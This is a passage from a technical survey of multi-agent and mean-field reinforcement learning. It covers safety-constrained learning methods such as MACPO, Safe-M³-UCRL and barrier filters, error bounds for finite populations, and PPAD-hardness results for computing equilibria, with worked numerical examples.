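To restore the link, Wang assumes that a deviating agent in a large group experiences nearly the same transitions and crowd as in the mean-field model. The equilibrium policy's error then approaches zero as the group grows. If the mismatch between the group and the model shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the error does too, so this rate is partly an assumption of the theorem.

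Wang's algorithm runs the best-response loop from the last section with worst-case policies and models, and moves the population distribution only partway to its new value in each round. The computation does not grow with the number of agents. The algorithm converges if the effect of the population's starting distribution fades quickly and if agents' behaviour depends only weakly on the population. As in ordinary mean-field games, the exact best response can jump suddenly, which can violate the second condition. A variant with smoothed responses converges under weaker conditions.

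This is a planning method that takes the set of possible models as given, not an actor-critic that learns from experience. Wang tested it on a small ring of positions, where agents can stay or move clockwise towards a goal and lose reward in crowded places. As the allowed model error grew, the robust policy's worst-case value fell much less than the ordinary equilibrium's. The gain from deviating fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. But the nominal model in this test sends every agent to a random position some of the time, which helps the population settle, and the radio example has no equivalent.

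## From 2021: Learning under safety constraints, for individuals and for whole populations

The robust methods in the last section protect an agent's reward when its observations or model are wrong, so they prevent collisions only if collisions lower the reward enough. A safety constraint limits collisions directly. Some methods set this limit for each agent, and others set it for the whole population.

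### The constrained Markov game

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, added limits to a cooperative Markov game. All agents share one reward, but each agent $i$ also incurs a cost $c_i(s,a_i)$ at every step, such as 1 for touching a wall, and has its own limit $d_i$. The agents look for the joint policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i^c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_{i,t})\Big] \le d_i \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

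A joint policy is feasible if it meets every limit. An agent's cost at each step depends on its own action, but the other agents influence its later costs because their actions affect the next state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car running a red light, which may not endanger other cars immediately, but the resulting traffic can put them at risk soon afterwards. An agent therefore needs the others' help to stay within its limit.

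### A price for breaking the limit

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. For a single agent, it replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J(\pi) - \lambda\big(J^c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm raises it when the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J^c(\pi) - d)\big\}.$$

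Suppose a delivery robot earns 5 more per run by driving fast than by driving slowly. It causes an average of 0.5 collisions per run when it drives fast and none when it drives slowly, and the limit is an average of 0.1. The best feasible policy is to drive fast on one run in five. With the multiplier, driving fast is worth $5 - 0.5\lambda$ more than driving slowly, so it is the better choice while $\lambda$ is below 10. The table shows what happens if $\eta = 8$ and the robot switches to the better speed after every update.

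| Round | Multiplier | Speed | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6 | Fast | 0.5 |
| 5 to 8 | 12.8, 12.0, 11.2, 10.4 | Slow | 0 |
| 9 | 9.6 | Fast | 0.5 |

Rounds 5 to 9 then repeat forever. The robot causes five times the allowed collisions in the first four rounds because the penalty for collisions starts at zero and takes time to rise. Later it drives fast in one round out of five, which averages exactly the limit of 0.1 collisions. As in fictitious play, only the average over the rounds is right. The policy in any one round is either too dangerous or more cautious than necessary, so the result depends on when the designer stops training.

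A smaller step size makes the multiplier swing less but prolongs the unsafe period at the start. With $\eta = 0.8$, the robot drives fast for the first 32 rounds. An actor that changes its policy gradually would swing less abruptly, but the multiplier would still take time to rise.

### Updating in turn

Gu and colleagues designed MACPO, or multi-agent constrained policy optimisation, to avoid unsafe rounds altogether. The agents update one after another in random order, and each takes a step small enough to bound its effect on everyone's costs. If $\pi$ is the current joint policy and $\bar\pi$ the new one, the bound is

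$$J_i^c(\bar\pi) \le J_i^c(\pi) + L_i(\bar\pi_i) + \nu_i \sum_{h} D(\pi_h, \bar\pi_h), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $L_i$ estimates how agent $i$'s own new policy changes its cost in the states that the current policies visit. The term $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in any state, which measures how far an agent's action probabilities move. The cost advantage $A_i$ is how much an action raises the agent's expected cost above its usual level.

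Each agent maximises the estimated gain in shared reward, minus a penalty for large changes to its policy, given the new policies of the agents that updated before it. It must keep its own bound below its limit, and its policy change must be small enough that no other agent's bound exceeds that agent's limit. Gu and colleagues conclude that the reward never falls and that no agent exceeds its limit in any round.

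This allows only tiny policy updates. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, $\nu_i$ is 39,600. If agent $i$'s expected cost is one unit below its limit, another agent can change its action probabilities by at most about 0.4 percentage points, even if it uses the whole margin. If agent $i$ is exactly at its limit, the agents that update before it cannot change their policies at all. The first joint policy must also be feasible, because otherwise the permitted divergence is negative and no policy qualifies.

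### A gap in the safety proof

The safety part of this conclusion does not always hold, as the red-light example shows. Suppose car 1 can only drive on, while car 2 runs a red light with probability 0.1. If car 2 runs the light, car 1 ends up in a dangerous jam at the next step and incurs a cost of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, car 1's expected cost is 0.09, just below a limit of 0.1.

Now car 2 starts to run the light half the time, and car 1's cost rises to 0.45. The bound allows no increase, because $L_1$ and $\nu_1$ are both zero. $L_1$ is zero because car 1's policy has not changed, and $\nu_1$ is zero because car 1 has only one action, so its advantage is always zero. If car 1 had actions that affected its cost, $\nu_1$ would be positive, but the bound could still fail, because for small policy changes the harm grows in proportion to the change while the penalty grows with its square.

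The proof starts from a single-agent result that requires the advantage of the whole joint action, but it uses the advantage of the agent's own action instead. This omits the effect of one agent's action on another's later costs, the same kind of externality that makes selfish agents act differently from a planner. A cost critic that evaluates joint actions would fix the bound, but each agent would then have to account for every other agent's costs when it updates. The reward part of the proof avoids the problem because each agent's estimate includes the new policies of the agents that updated before it.

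### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian in practice

The practical version of MACPO replaces the largest divergence over all states with an average over sampled states. It also approximates reward and cost by linear functions and the divergence by a quadratic one. A line search then shrinks the step until it gives an improvement within the limit on the sampled data. If no such step exists, the agent takes one that only reduces its cost. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out that, because of sampling errors and these approximations, practical updates do not guarantee that every run respects the constraints. Even the exact theory limits only the expected cost.

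MAPPO-Lagrangian, the second algorithm from Gu and colleagues, also updates the agents in turn but uses multipliers to enforce the limits. It keeps steps small by clipping, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. Each round, every agent resets its multipliers to zero, then takes a few gradient steps on its policy and multipliers together. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the algorithm takes less computation than MACPO on most difficult tasks but gives no hard safety guarantee.

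Gu and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents. In the ant-like robots' tasks, for example, the cost was 1 whenever the robot came within 1.8 metres of a wall or toppled over. Over five random seeds, both algorithms reduced the cost to zero or nearly zero, while three unconstrained algorithms kept breaking the limits. Neither safe algorithm got a higher reward than HAPPO, one of the unconstrained three, on any task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally got a higher reward than MACPO, but its cost fell less steadily early in training, when its five gradient steps per round could be too few.

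The robots started with unsafe policies, so they exceeded their safety limits early in training. The tests also don't cover the red-light problem, in which car 2 can benefit from running the light while car 1 is harmed. In the tests, a leg that steers the robot into a wall is harmed along with the rest of the robot.

### Limiting the population's distribution

Giving each agent its own limit becomes impractical in very large populations. Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Model-Based Multi-Agent Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the distribution of a cooperating population. Their algorithm, Safe-M³-UCRL, looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies

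$$h(\mu_t) \ge C \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the distribution of agents over states. The function $h$ can be the entropy $-\sum_s \mu(s)\ln\mu(s)$, which is highest when the agents are spread evenly. If 70% of a fleet is in one of four districts and 10% in each of the others, its entropy is 68% of the maximum. With shares of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, it is 88%. A limit of 85% therefore rules out the first distribution and permits the second.

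The algorithm isn't given the rule for how actions move the agents, so after every episode it fits a model to the recorded movements. For each state, distribution and action, the model predicts the next state and gives a confidence range that should contain the true average. The algorithm then chooses a policy in three steps.

First, it bounds the Wasserstein distance between the predicted distribution $\tilde\mu_t$ and the real one by $\epsilon_t$. This distance is how far the agents would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

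Second, it tightens the limit. If $h$ changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of distance, then

$$h(\tilde\mu_t) \ge C + L_h\,\epsilon_t \quad \text{implies} \quad h(\mu_t) \ge C.$$

For example, if the model's error could lower entropy by 5 percentage points, a plan has to reach 90% to meet an 85% minimum. The required margin shrinks as the model improves.

Third, the algorithm maximises the reward plus a barrier term:

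$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t + w \ln\big(h(\tilde\mu_{t+1}) - C - L_h\,\epsilon_{t+1}\big)\Big].$$

With $w = 1$, the barrier term is −0.7 when the plan is 0.5 inside the tightened limit and −4.6 when it is 0.01 inside. It falls to minus infinity at the limit, so an optimiser that starts inside gains nothing by crossing. The algorithm plans with the movements within the confidence ranges that would give the highest objective. This optimism leads it to try actions whose effects are uncertain, while the margin guards against the resulting errors.

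If the confidence ranges are right, then with high probability the real distribution stays safe in every training episode. But the proven margin grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the policy and the true movements each change by at most one unit per unit of change in their inputs, the margin after 12 steps is more than a billion times the model's largest uncertainty, even if that uncertainty is the same everywhere. On a one-by-one map, distributions are at most 2 apart, so the margin would be informative only with an almost perfect model.

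### Repositioning vehicles in Shenzhen

Jusup and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated ride-hailing fleet in Shenzhen. They used vehicle data from five weeks in 2016, between 19:00 and 22:00 each evening, to estimate where trips begin and end. A 25×25 grid divides the city centre into cells about 550 metres wide, and each evening has 12 steps of 15 minutes. At every step, passengers' trips move some of the vehicles, and the policy then repositions the fleet. The reward increases as the distribution of vehicles more closely matches demand.

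Demand was concentrated in some areas, with an entropy of 67% of the maximum. The safety limit required the distribution of vehicles to have an entropy of at least 85% of the maximum, to keep vehicles available in residential areas with few customers. Each evening started with the vehicles spread evenly, which is always safe.

An unconstrained policy matched demand well but broke the limit. Safe-M³-UCRL's policy stayed within the limit throughout the evening and sent more vehicles to the northwest and northeast. The algorithm took about 80 simulated days to match a version that knew the true movements when it learned from one reporting vehicle, and about 15 when it learned from ten.

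The learned policy reached an entropy of 96%, far above the limit. In another run, the limit was only 50%, but entropy still never fell below 85%. The barrier term, which keeps pushing the plan away from the limit, therefore seems to have determined the spread more than the limit did. As a result, the fleet probably matched demand less closely than the limit allowed. Barrier methods usually reduce the weight $w$ step by step to avoid this.

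When Jusup and colleagues applied the policy to 10,000 individual vehicles, entropy was still 92%. The real fleet had about 17,000 vehicles in 2016. But the simulation let vehicles cross the map freely and reposition instantly, and it fixed every ride at 15 minutes.

The tests also don't meet the conditions of the proof. The model was an ensemble of neural networks, whose confidence ranges may be too narrow, although Jusup and colleagues found them accurate enough here. Both tests limited entropy, but they set $L_h$ to 0.1 for the vehicles and to 0.0001 in the second test, with a swarm on a circle. In the swarm test, the first data came from a random policy that no safety constraint had checked.

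### What a limit on the population protects

The policy sent some of the 10,000 vehicles into water or to places without roads. Jusup and colleagues attribute this partly to approximation errors and partly to the constraint, which guarantees nothing about individual vehicles. Entropy measures only how evenly the fleet is spread, so a vehicle in a lake counts as much as one on a residential street. They suggest giving water and roadless areas no weight in the constraint.

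An entropy limit also does not guarantee service in any particular neighbourhood. A fleet spread evenly over 238 of the 625 cells has 85% of the maximum entropy, although the other 387 cells are empty. To guarantee service everywhere, the designer would have to set a minimum for each area.

Limits on average risk have a similar weakness. The table shows which of three example fleets meet a 1% limit at each level. Each fleet has 1,000 vehicles in ten groups of 100, with ten expected accidents in total.

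| How the risk is spread | Whole fleet | Every group | Every vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle has a 1% risk | Met | Met | Met |
| One vehicle in each group is certain to crash | Met | Met | Broken |
| Ten vehicles in one group are certain to crash | Met | Broken | Broken |

A limit per group prevents the designer from concentrating all the risk in one district, but only a limit per vehicle protects the one vehicle in each group that would otherwise be certain to crash.

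In a mean-field model, even a limit on each vehicle's risk can fail to protect every vehicle. All vehicles follow the same policy, so their risks differ only because they start in different places. If starting places are random, each vehicle has a 1% risk before it learns where it starts, even if the policy is certain to crash the ten vehicles nearest the lake. The limit must therefore hold for every starting state. A limit on the distribution also cannot rule out a single crash, because one vehicle's share of an infinite population is zero.

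Individual limits do not protect the population either. Suppose 1,000 vehicles run the same faulty software, and there is a 1% chance that the fault makes them all crash on the same day. Each vehicle has a 1% risk and meets its limit, but the emergency services could face 1,000 accidents at once. Individual limits can also miss crowding, since a vehicle can be in a permitted place at a permitted speed and still add to a dangerous jam. A designer who wants to protect both individuals and the population therefore needs limits for each.

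### Separate limits in a network

*Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returns to individual limits, but without a central trainer. "Primal-dual" means the algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multipliers. Each agent has its own limit and multiplier, and its policy depends on its own state and policy parameters and those of its neighbours. Agents exchange policy parameters and multipliers only with direct neighbours and estimate those of agents further away.

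An agent learns only from rewards and costs within a fixed number of links in the network. The resulting error shrinks exponentially as this range grows, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ and policies that depend only on direct neighbours, each extra link reduces the error bound by just 10%.

Dai and colleagues prove that at some point during training, the policy is stationary to within this error, meaning that no small change to it would noticeably improve the reward minus the weighted costs. They acknowledge that such a policy may still break the limits. In the delivery example, if the multiplier is exactly 10, driving fast and driving slowly are equally good. Always driving fast is then stationary, although it causes five times the permitted collisions.

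The simulation had 25 transmitters sharing 16 access points. Transmissions failed if two agents used the same access point at once, and each agent was limited to transmitting in about 36% of time slots, weighted by the discount factor. All the agents started over their limits. Over 16 random seeds, the new algorithm brought them within the limits sooner than MAPPO-Lagrangian and an older primal-dual method did, and it delivered more packets. The limits held after training in this simulation, but no theorem guarantees that they will hold elsewhere.

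### The epigraph method

In *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider agents that share a cost and must keep a function $c(x)$ of the state at or below zero at all times, not just on average. The agents can make decisions at irregular intervals.

Suppose a team can take a shortcut that costs 3, a detour that costs 5 or a long detour that costs 8. The worst values of $c$ along these routes are 0.5, −0.1 and −1, respectively. The shortcut is unsafe, so the lowest safe cost is 5. But if an obstacle shifts slightly and the detour's worst value becomes 0.1, the lowest safe cost jumps to 8, and neural networks approximate such jumps poorly.

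The epigraph method avoids the jump by introducing a cost budget $z$ and defining

$$V(x,z) = \min_{u}\ \max\Big\{\max_t c(x_t),\ \text{total cost} - z\Big\},$$

where $u$ is the agents' joint plan. If $V$ is at most zero, some plan is both safe and within the budget. The best safe cost is the smallest $z$ for which this is true. In the example, a budget of 4 gives $V = 0.5$, so no plan qualifies, and a budget of 5 gives $V = 0$ through the detour. When the obstacle shifts, $V$ at a budget of 5 rises only from 0 to 0.1.

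Earlier versions trained the networks on random budgets and had to search for the right one at every step of execution. Wang and colleagues compute the budget during training instead. One critic predicts the total cost and another the worst future value of $c$. If the second critic predicts no violation, the budget is set to the predicted cost, and the actor is trained to reduce cost. If it predicts a violation, no budget is large enough, so the budget is set to its upper limit and the actor is trained to improve safety. After training, the actor runs without the critics or a budget.

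The researchers counted an evaluation run as unsafe if it contained any violation. In simulated navigation and robot control, their method had nearly the lowest cost and violation rate in every scenario. MACPO avoided violations well but was overly cautious. The researchers describe Lagrangian methods as unstable when limits are tight. Setting the budget below the computed value led to many more violations and only slightly lower costs.

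The theory shows that $V$ is the unique solution of a differential equation, but not that the trained networks find that solution or that the resulting policy is safe. During training, the agents learn about collisions partly by colliding. The trained policy's safety therefore has to be measured, and it depends on how accurate the critics were.

### Filtering actions

A safety filter can protect agents from the first training step, because it corrects dangerous actions before the agents take them. Many filters use a control barrier function $b(x)$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

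$$\dot b(x) \ge -\alpha\, b(x),$$

so the agent must approach the boundary ever more slowly. If the learner proposes another action, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. Let $b$ be a vehicle's distance from a wall and $\alpha = 0.5$ per second. The vehicle may then approach at up to 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, and at 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. In theory, it never hits the wall.

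This guarantee depends on the model. Suppose the ground slopes and the vehicle slides towards the wall at an extra 0.3 metres per second that the model leaves out. If it starts 4 metres away and always drives at the highest permitted speed, it hits the wall after about four seconds.

Other agents can break the guarantee too. Suppose two vehicles face each other 10 metres apart and decide once per second how far to move. Each vehicle's safety filter treats the other vehicle as stationary and permits a move of up to 60% of the gap. Either vehicle could safely move 6 metres alone, but they collide if both do. If each filter permits only 30%, the gap shrinks to 4 metres after one second and 1.6 after two, but never closes. The filters therefore need a rule, set in advance, for dividing the available space.

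When no reliable model exists, an algorithm can learn the barrier function from data, but the protection then depends on what it has learned. The learned barrier in Wang and colleagues' comparison kept violations reasonably low but tended to be too cautious. They note that errors in its gradient distort the set of states it classifies as safe.

Constraint-manifold methods build safety limits into the choice of actions instead of correcting unsafe actions afterwards. They add variables that turn the limits into equations, and let the agent choose only movements along the surface where those equations hold. Like a barrier filter, this can keep an agent safe throughout training, but only if the model describes the surface correctly and the controller can follow it.

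A filter can also stop two vehicles at a junction where neither can proceed safely unless the other waits. Both stay safe, but neither moves until something determines which goes first.

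## From 2022: Proofs of how inaccurate and how hard mean-field solutions can be

A plan that keeps an infinite population within a safety limit protects a real fleet only if the fleet's distribution follows the predicted one. Similarly, a mean-field equilibrium has zero exploitability in the infinite game, but its exploitability may be large among the finite number of agents a designer has to control. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) examines how well a mean-field equilibrium describes the finite game, and whether it is easier to compute than an equilibrium of that game.

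They assumed only that rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the population's distribution. Without this condition, an equilibrium may not exist.

### How errors in the crowd grow

Even if all $N$ agents follow the equilibrium policy, chance moves their distribution away from the mean-field prediction. If a million agents each toss a coin to choose a side, the number on the left typically differs from half a million by about 500. As a share of the population, this error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

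Every step adds a new chance error and carries over the old one. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can magnify the difference between two crowds that follow the same policy. Up to a constant, the expected error after $h$ steps is then at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\big(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^h\big).$$

For a million agents and 20 steps, this is 0.002 if $L = 0.5$, 0.021 if $L = 1$, and about 2,100 if $L = 2$. The distance used here between two distributions is at most 2, so the last figure is no use to a designer.

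From this, Yardim and colleagues derived upper bounds on exploitability in the finite game with $H$ steps. Again up to constants, they are

$$\frac{H^3}{\sqrt N} \ \text{ if } L = 1, \qquad \frac{H^2\,(1-L^H)}{(1-L)\sqrt N} \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Above $L = 1$, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon. Even at $L = 1$, with a million agents and 20 steps, the bound is 8, while an agent can earn at most 20 in total. For stationary games, which have no fixed end, the bound is $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt{N}$ and requires $L \le 1$.

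### A crowd that tips over

Yardim and colleagues also proved that the exponential growth can be real, by constructing a game in which it happens. Agents start on the left or the right with equal probability. In each round of two steps, they choose action A or B, collect a reward, and move to a new side. If a share $x$ of the crowd is on the left, every agent goes left next with probability

$$\tfrac12 + 8\big(x - \tfrac12\big),$$

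cut off at 0 and 1. Their actions have no effect on this. An exactly even split stays even, but each round multiplies any imbalance by about eight.

An agent that chooses A earns the share of the crowd on its own side divided by the share on the fuller side. Choosing B earns the other side's share divided by that same number. When the sides are equally full, both actions earn 1. A small bonus for the less popular action makes an even mix of A and B the only mean-field equilibrium.

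The table follows a million agents after a typical initial imbalance, leaving out small bonuses and later chance errors.

| Round | Share on the left | Reward from the equilibrium mix | Reward from always choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.05% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50.4% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 75.6% | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 5 to 10 | 100% | 0.50 each | 1.00 each |

Over these 20 steps, an agent that always chooses A earns about 9.8, compared with 6.6 for an agent that follows the equilibrium. Multiplying the number of agents by a million would delay the collapse by only about seven steps.

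In general, the theorem shows that exploitability in such a game grows in proportion to $H$ unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, which is about a million at $H = 20$. This is only a scaling result, so a million agents may not be enough. Keeping the two sides roughly equal for all 20 steps would take well over $10^{16}$ agents. Because its constants are loose, the proof guarantees a loss for a million agents only at horizons beyond about 115 steps, although the table shows a large loss much earlier.

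The finite game has a good solution that the mean-field model misses. If everyone always chooses A, nobody can gain much by switching, and once the crowd has tipped, everyone earns twice as much as under the mean-field policy.

The game also shows how a safety limit on the distribution can fail. The infinite population stays evenly split between the two sides, with the highest possible entropy, while the real crowd ends up on one side, with zero entropy.

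A similar construction for stationary games gives a lower bound on exploitability of order

$$N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)} \quad \text{for } \gamma > 1/\sqrt2 .$$

The crowd takes roughly $\log_2 N$ steps to tip, and losses after that are discounted by a factor of $\gamma^{\log_2 N}$, which is the same expression. At $\gamma = 0.99$ with a million agents, this factor is still about 0.82, whereas $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.001. Halving the factor would require $2^{69}$ times as many agents.

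Both constructions depend on $L$ being above 1, so that the dynamics magnify small differences between crowds. If agents' movements do not depend on the population, $L$ is at most 1 and neither construction applies.

### Newer bounds

Work since 2025 has found more conditions under which the error stays small. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) proves this for the easiest case, in which the population does not affect transitions. The agents that follow the equilibrium policy then move independently, so their errors largely average out.

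*Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) allows transitions to depend somewhat on the population. It covers systems in which only a batch of agents acts at each step, and it bounds exploitability by $C/\sqrt N$, where $C$ is a constant, as long as a measure of this dependence stays below 1. If the acting agents' transitions depend too strongly on the population, no batch size satisfies the condition.

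The exploitability bound for MF-Diffuser, the offline method of Li and colleagues, grows only as $H^2/\sqrt N$, but it assumes that the horizon times a measure of how much each step magnifies errors stays below a fixed constant. If that constant is 1, each step may magnify errors by up to 5% in a 20-step task, but by only 0.5% in a 200-step task.

For a class of continuous-time games, *Uniform-in-Time Convergence Rates to a Nonlinear Markov Chain* (2025) proves that the distribution's error stays within $C/\sqrt N$ at all times, so it does not accumulate. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) bounds the gap in exploitability for populations with several groups. This bound is an average over all agents, so a few could still gain a lot by deviating.

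None of these bounds helps when a crowd's movements can reinforce themselves enough to shift its overall behavior, so a designer has to check how strong this feedback is before relying on a large $N$.

### What PPAD-complete means

PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find it. Its defining example resembles a maze in which every room has at most one entrance and one exit. The searcher starts in a room with only an exit and must find another room with only one door. Such a room exists because the path cannot revisit a room and the number of rooms is finite. But a short computer program can describe a maze with $2^{100}$ rooms, and the path may pass through most of them.

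A method is fast if its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. P is the class of problems with fast methods. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a payoff table is PPAD-complete. Most researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no fast method, but nobody has proved it.

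### Why mean-field games are no easier in general

Yardim and colleagues proved that solving both finite-horizon and stationary mean-field games is PPAD-complete if rewards and transitions are assumed only to be Lipschitz. This holds even when the reward and transition functions are built from ordinary arithmetic, maxima and minima.

One of their proofs turns a two-player payoff table into a mean-field game with two steps. Half the agents start in a state that assigns them to the row player, and half in a state that assigns them to the column player. In the first step, each agent moves to a state that represents one of its player's actions. In the second, an agent in row $i$ earns

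$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, q_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the row player's payoff and $q_j$ is the share of the column half that chose column $j$. The column half earns the corresponding payoffs. In a mean-field equilibrium, each half chooses only best replies to the other, so the two sets of shares form a Nash equilibrium of the table. All agents follow the same rules, but this doesn't simplify the problem because an agent's state records which player it belongs to.

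In this game, the population does not affect transitions, and rewards are linear in the population distribution. $L$ is therefore at most 1, so accuracy is not the obstacle, but computing a solution is still hard. With linear rewards, the proof does not rule out a method whose running time grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With more general rewards, even two-step games are hard to solve at a fixed accuracy, scaled by the number of states.

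In stationary games, finding a distribution that stays the same is PPAD-complete even under one fixed policy. Many algorithms, including some of the best-response loops in an earlier section, assume this step can be done. It is easy when the crowd's dynamics are a contraction.

These proofs assume that the algorithm knows the full game, so learning from samples cannot be easier in the worst case. But since the problems belong to PPAD, they are no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game given as a payoff table. The mean-field model makes the size of the problem independent of the number of agents, but the computing time may still grow exponentially with the number of states.

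### Stationary equilibria in Markov games

Coarse correlated equilibria are usually easier to compute than Nash equilibria. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, agents receive a recommended joint action through a shared signal at each step, and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and follow its own policy. In a game with a single payoff table, linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly.

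Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that this advantage disappears in Markov games if the policy must be stationary, or depend only on the current state. Finding such an equilibrium policy is PPAD-hard even for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed accuracy. The proof needs no further assumption if the equilibrium condition must hold from every state, but it relies on the unproven "PCP for PPAD" conjecture if the condition must hold only on average over the starting states.

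When players take turns, only one acts in each state, so there is nothing to correlate, and every such equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that this is not the only source of the difficulty, because the problem remains PPAD-complete when both players can affect rewards in the same state, only one controls the transitions, and each has two actions.

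Unless P equals PPAD, both results rule out a fast general method for stationary policies, but not for policies that also depend on the step number. If the game is known, one can compute such a policy backwards from the last step. If it is unknown, SPoCMAR, an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues, learns one with a number of samples that grows only linearly in the number of agents, provided the agents share a source of random numbers. These policies are larger because they need separate instructions for each step, about 460 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a permitted error of 0.01. V-learning, another fast method that Garrido-Merchán describes, produces policies that depend on the history of play.

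### A game whose equilibria form a loop

A learning rule might take little computation and still never converge. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved a limit of this kind in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), published the following year as *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*. Their proof uses a game with three actions per player.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | **1, 1** | 0, −1 | **−1, 1** |
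| **2** | −1, 0 | **0, 0** | **−1, 0** |
| **3** | **1, −1** | **0, −1** | −2, −2 |

From (1, 1), the column player can gradually shift from action 1 to action 3, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium. The row player can then shift from action 1 to action 2, and so on through (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1) back to the start, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

No continuous rule can move the whole space of strategies onto the loop, because the loop has a hole and the space does not. Similarly, you cannot pull a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it.

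The theorem covers every continuous, deterministic, memoryless rule, including rules that use everyone's payoffs, which Hart and Mas-Colell's uncoupled rules cannot do. In this game, no such rule makes the Nash equilibria exactly the strategies that play keeps returning to when arbitrarily small nudges are allowed.

This theorem is weaker than it may sound. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that a rule can pick one equilibrium and send the players straight towards it. Play then reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, although the players abandon all the other equilibria. The theorem also does not apply to rules that use randomness or memory. Most algorithms in this field use both, since they sample actions and store past experience.

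The game is also degenerate, meaning it depends on exact ties between payoffs. Almost any small change to the payoffs leaves only isolated equilibria, and then a rule with the required property exists. Milionis and colleagues extended their theorem to approximate equilibria, where it holds for some games even after small changes to their payoffs. But this version also rules out only convergence to exactly the whole set of approximate equilibria, so a rule that leads to one of them can still exist.

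The practical obstacle is having to know where the equilibrium is. Biggar and colleagues show that if a program could quickly compute the direction of a straight path to an equilibrium, another could quickly search along that line and find it, so P would equal PPAD. They conjecture that P would also equal PPAD if some rule reached Nash equilibrium in every game with little computation per step. This remains unproven because such a rule might need exponentially many steps. They also show that one standard kind of proof, which relies only on querying the rule and not on its internal workings, is unlikely to settle the question.

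### Which problems escape

All these theorems concern worst cases, and problems with more structure can avoid some of them. The table, which omits constants, combines the accuracy bounds with earlier convergence results that Yardim and colleagues compiled.

| Assumptions beyond Lipschitz | Exploitability in the finite game | Work needed to compute the equilibrium within $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
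| None, fixed horizon | Can grow exponentially with $H$ until $N$ is very large | PPAD-complete |
| The crowd does not affect transitions | $H^3/\sqrt N$ | PPAD-complete, even with two steps |
| The same, with monotone rewards | $H^3/\sqrt N$ | About $1/\varepsilon$, in continuous-time analysis |
| Stationary game, contracting crowd dynamics, smoothed responses | $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$, plus a bias from smoothing | About $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples |

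Games with a potential can be easier too. For a class of mean-field games with a concave potential, one method needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations.

Difficult games may also be rare. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that a simple rule reaches an equilibrium without randomised strategies in all but an exponentially small fraction of the many-player games that have one. However, that fraction is taken over all possible payoff tables, and the payoffs on roads and in markets are far from random. Tipping needs only a tendency to follow the majority, which is common in real crowds.

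The PPAD results do not apply to cooperative problems, because the planner solves a single optimisation, but these problems can still be hard. As Carmona and Laurière explain, the population's distribution becomes part of the state of the decision problem. A table that records shares in steps of 1% needs about 4.6 million entries for a population spread over five states and more than four trillion for ten.

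Cooperation does not remove the accuracy problem either. In the tipping game, the crowd ends up on one side whatever the agents choose, so a planner who relies on the predicted even split makes the same mistake as the selfish agents. A planner who observes the real distribution can tell everyone to choose A once the crowd starts to tip.

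## From 2022: Steering simultaneous learners toward the cooperative equilibrium

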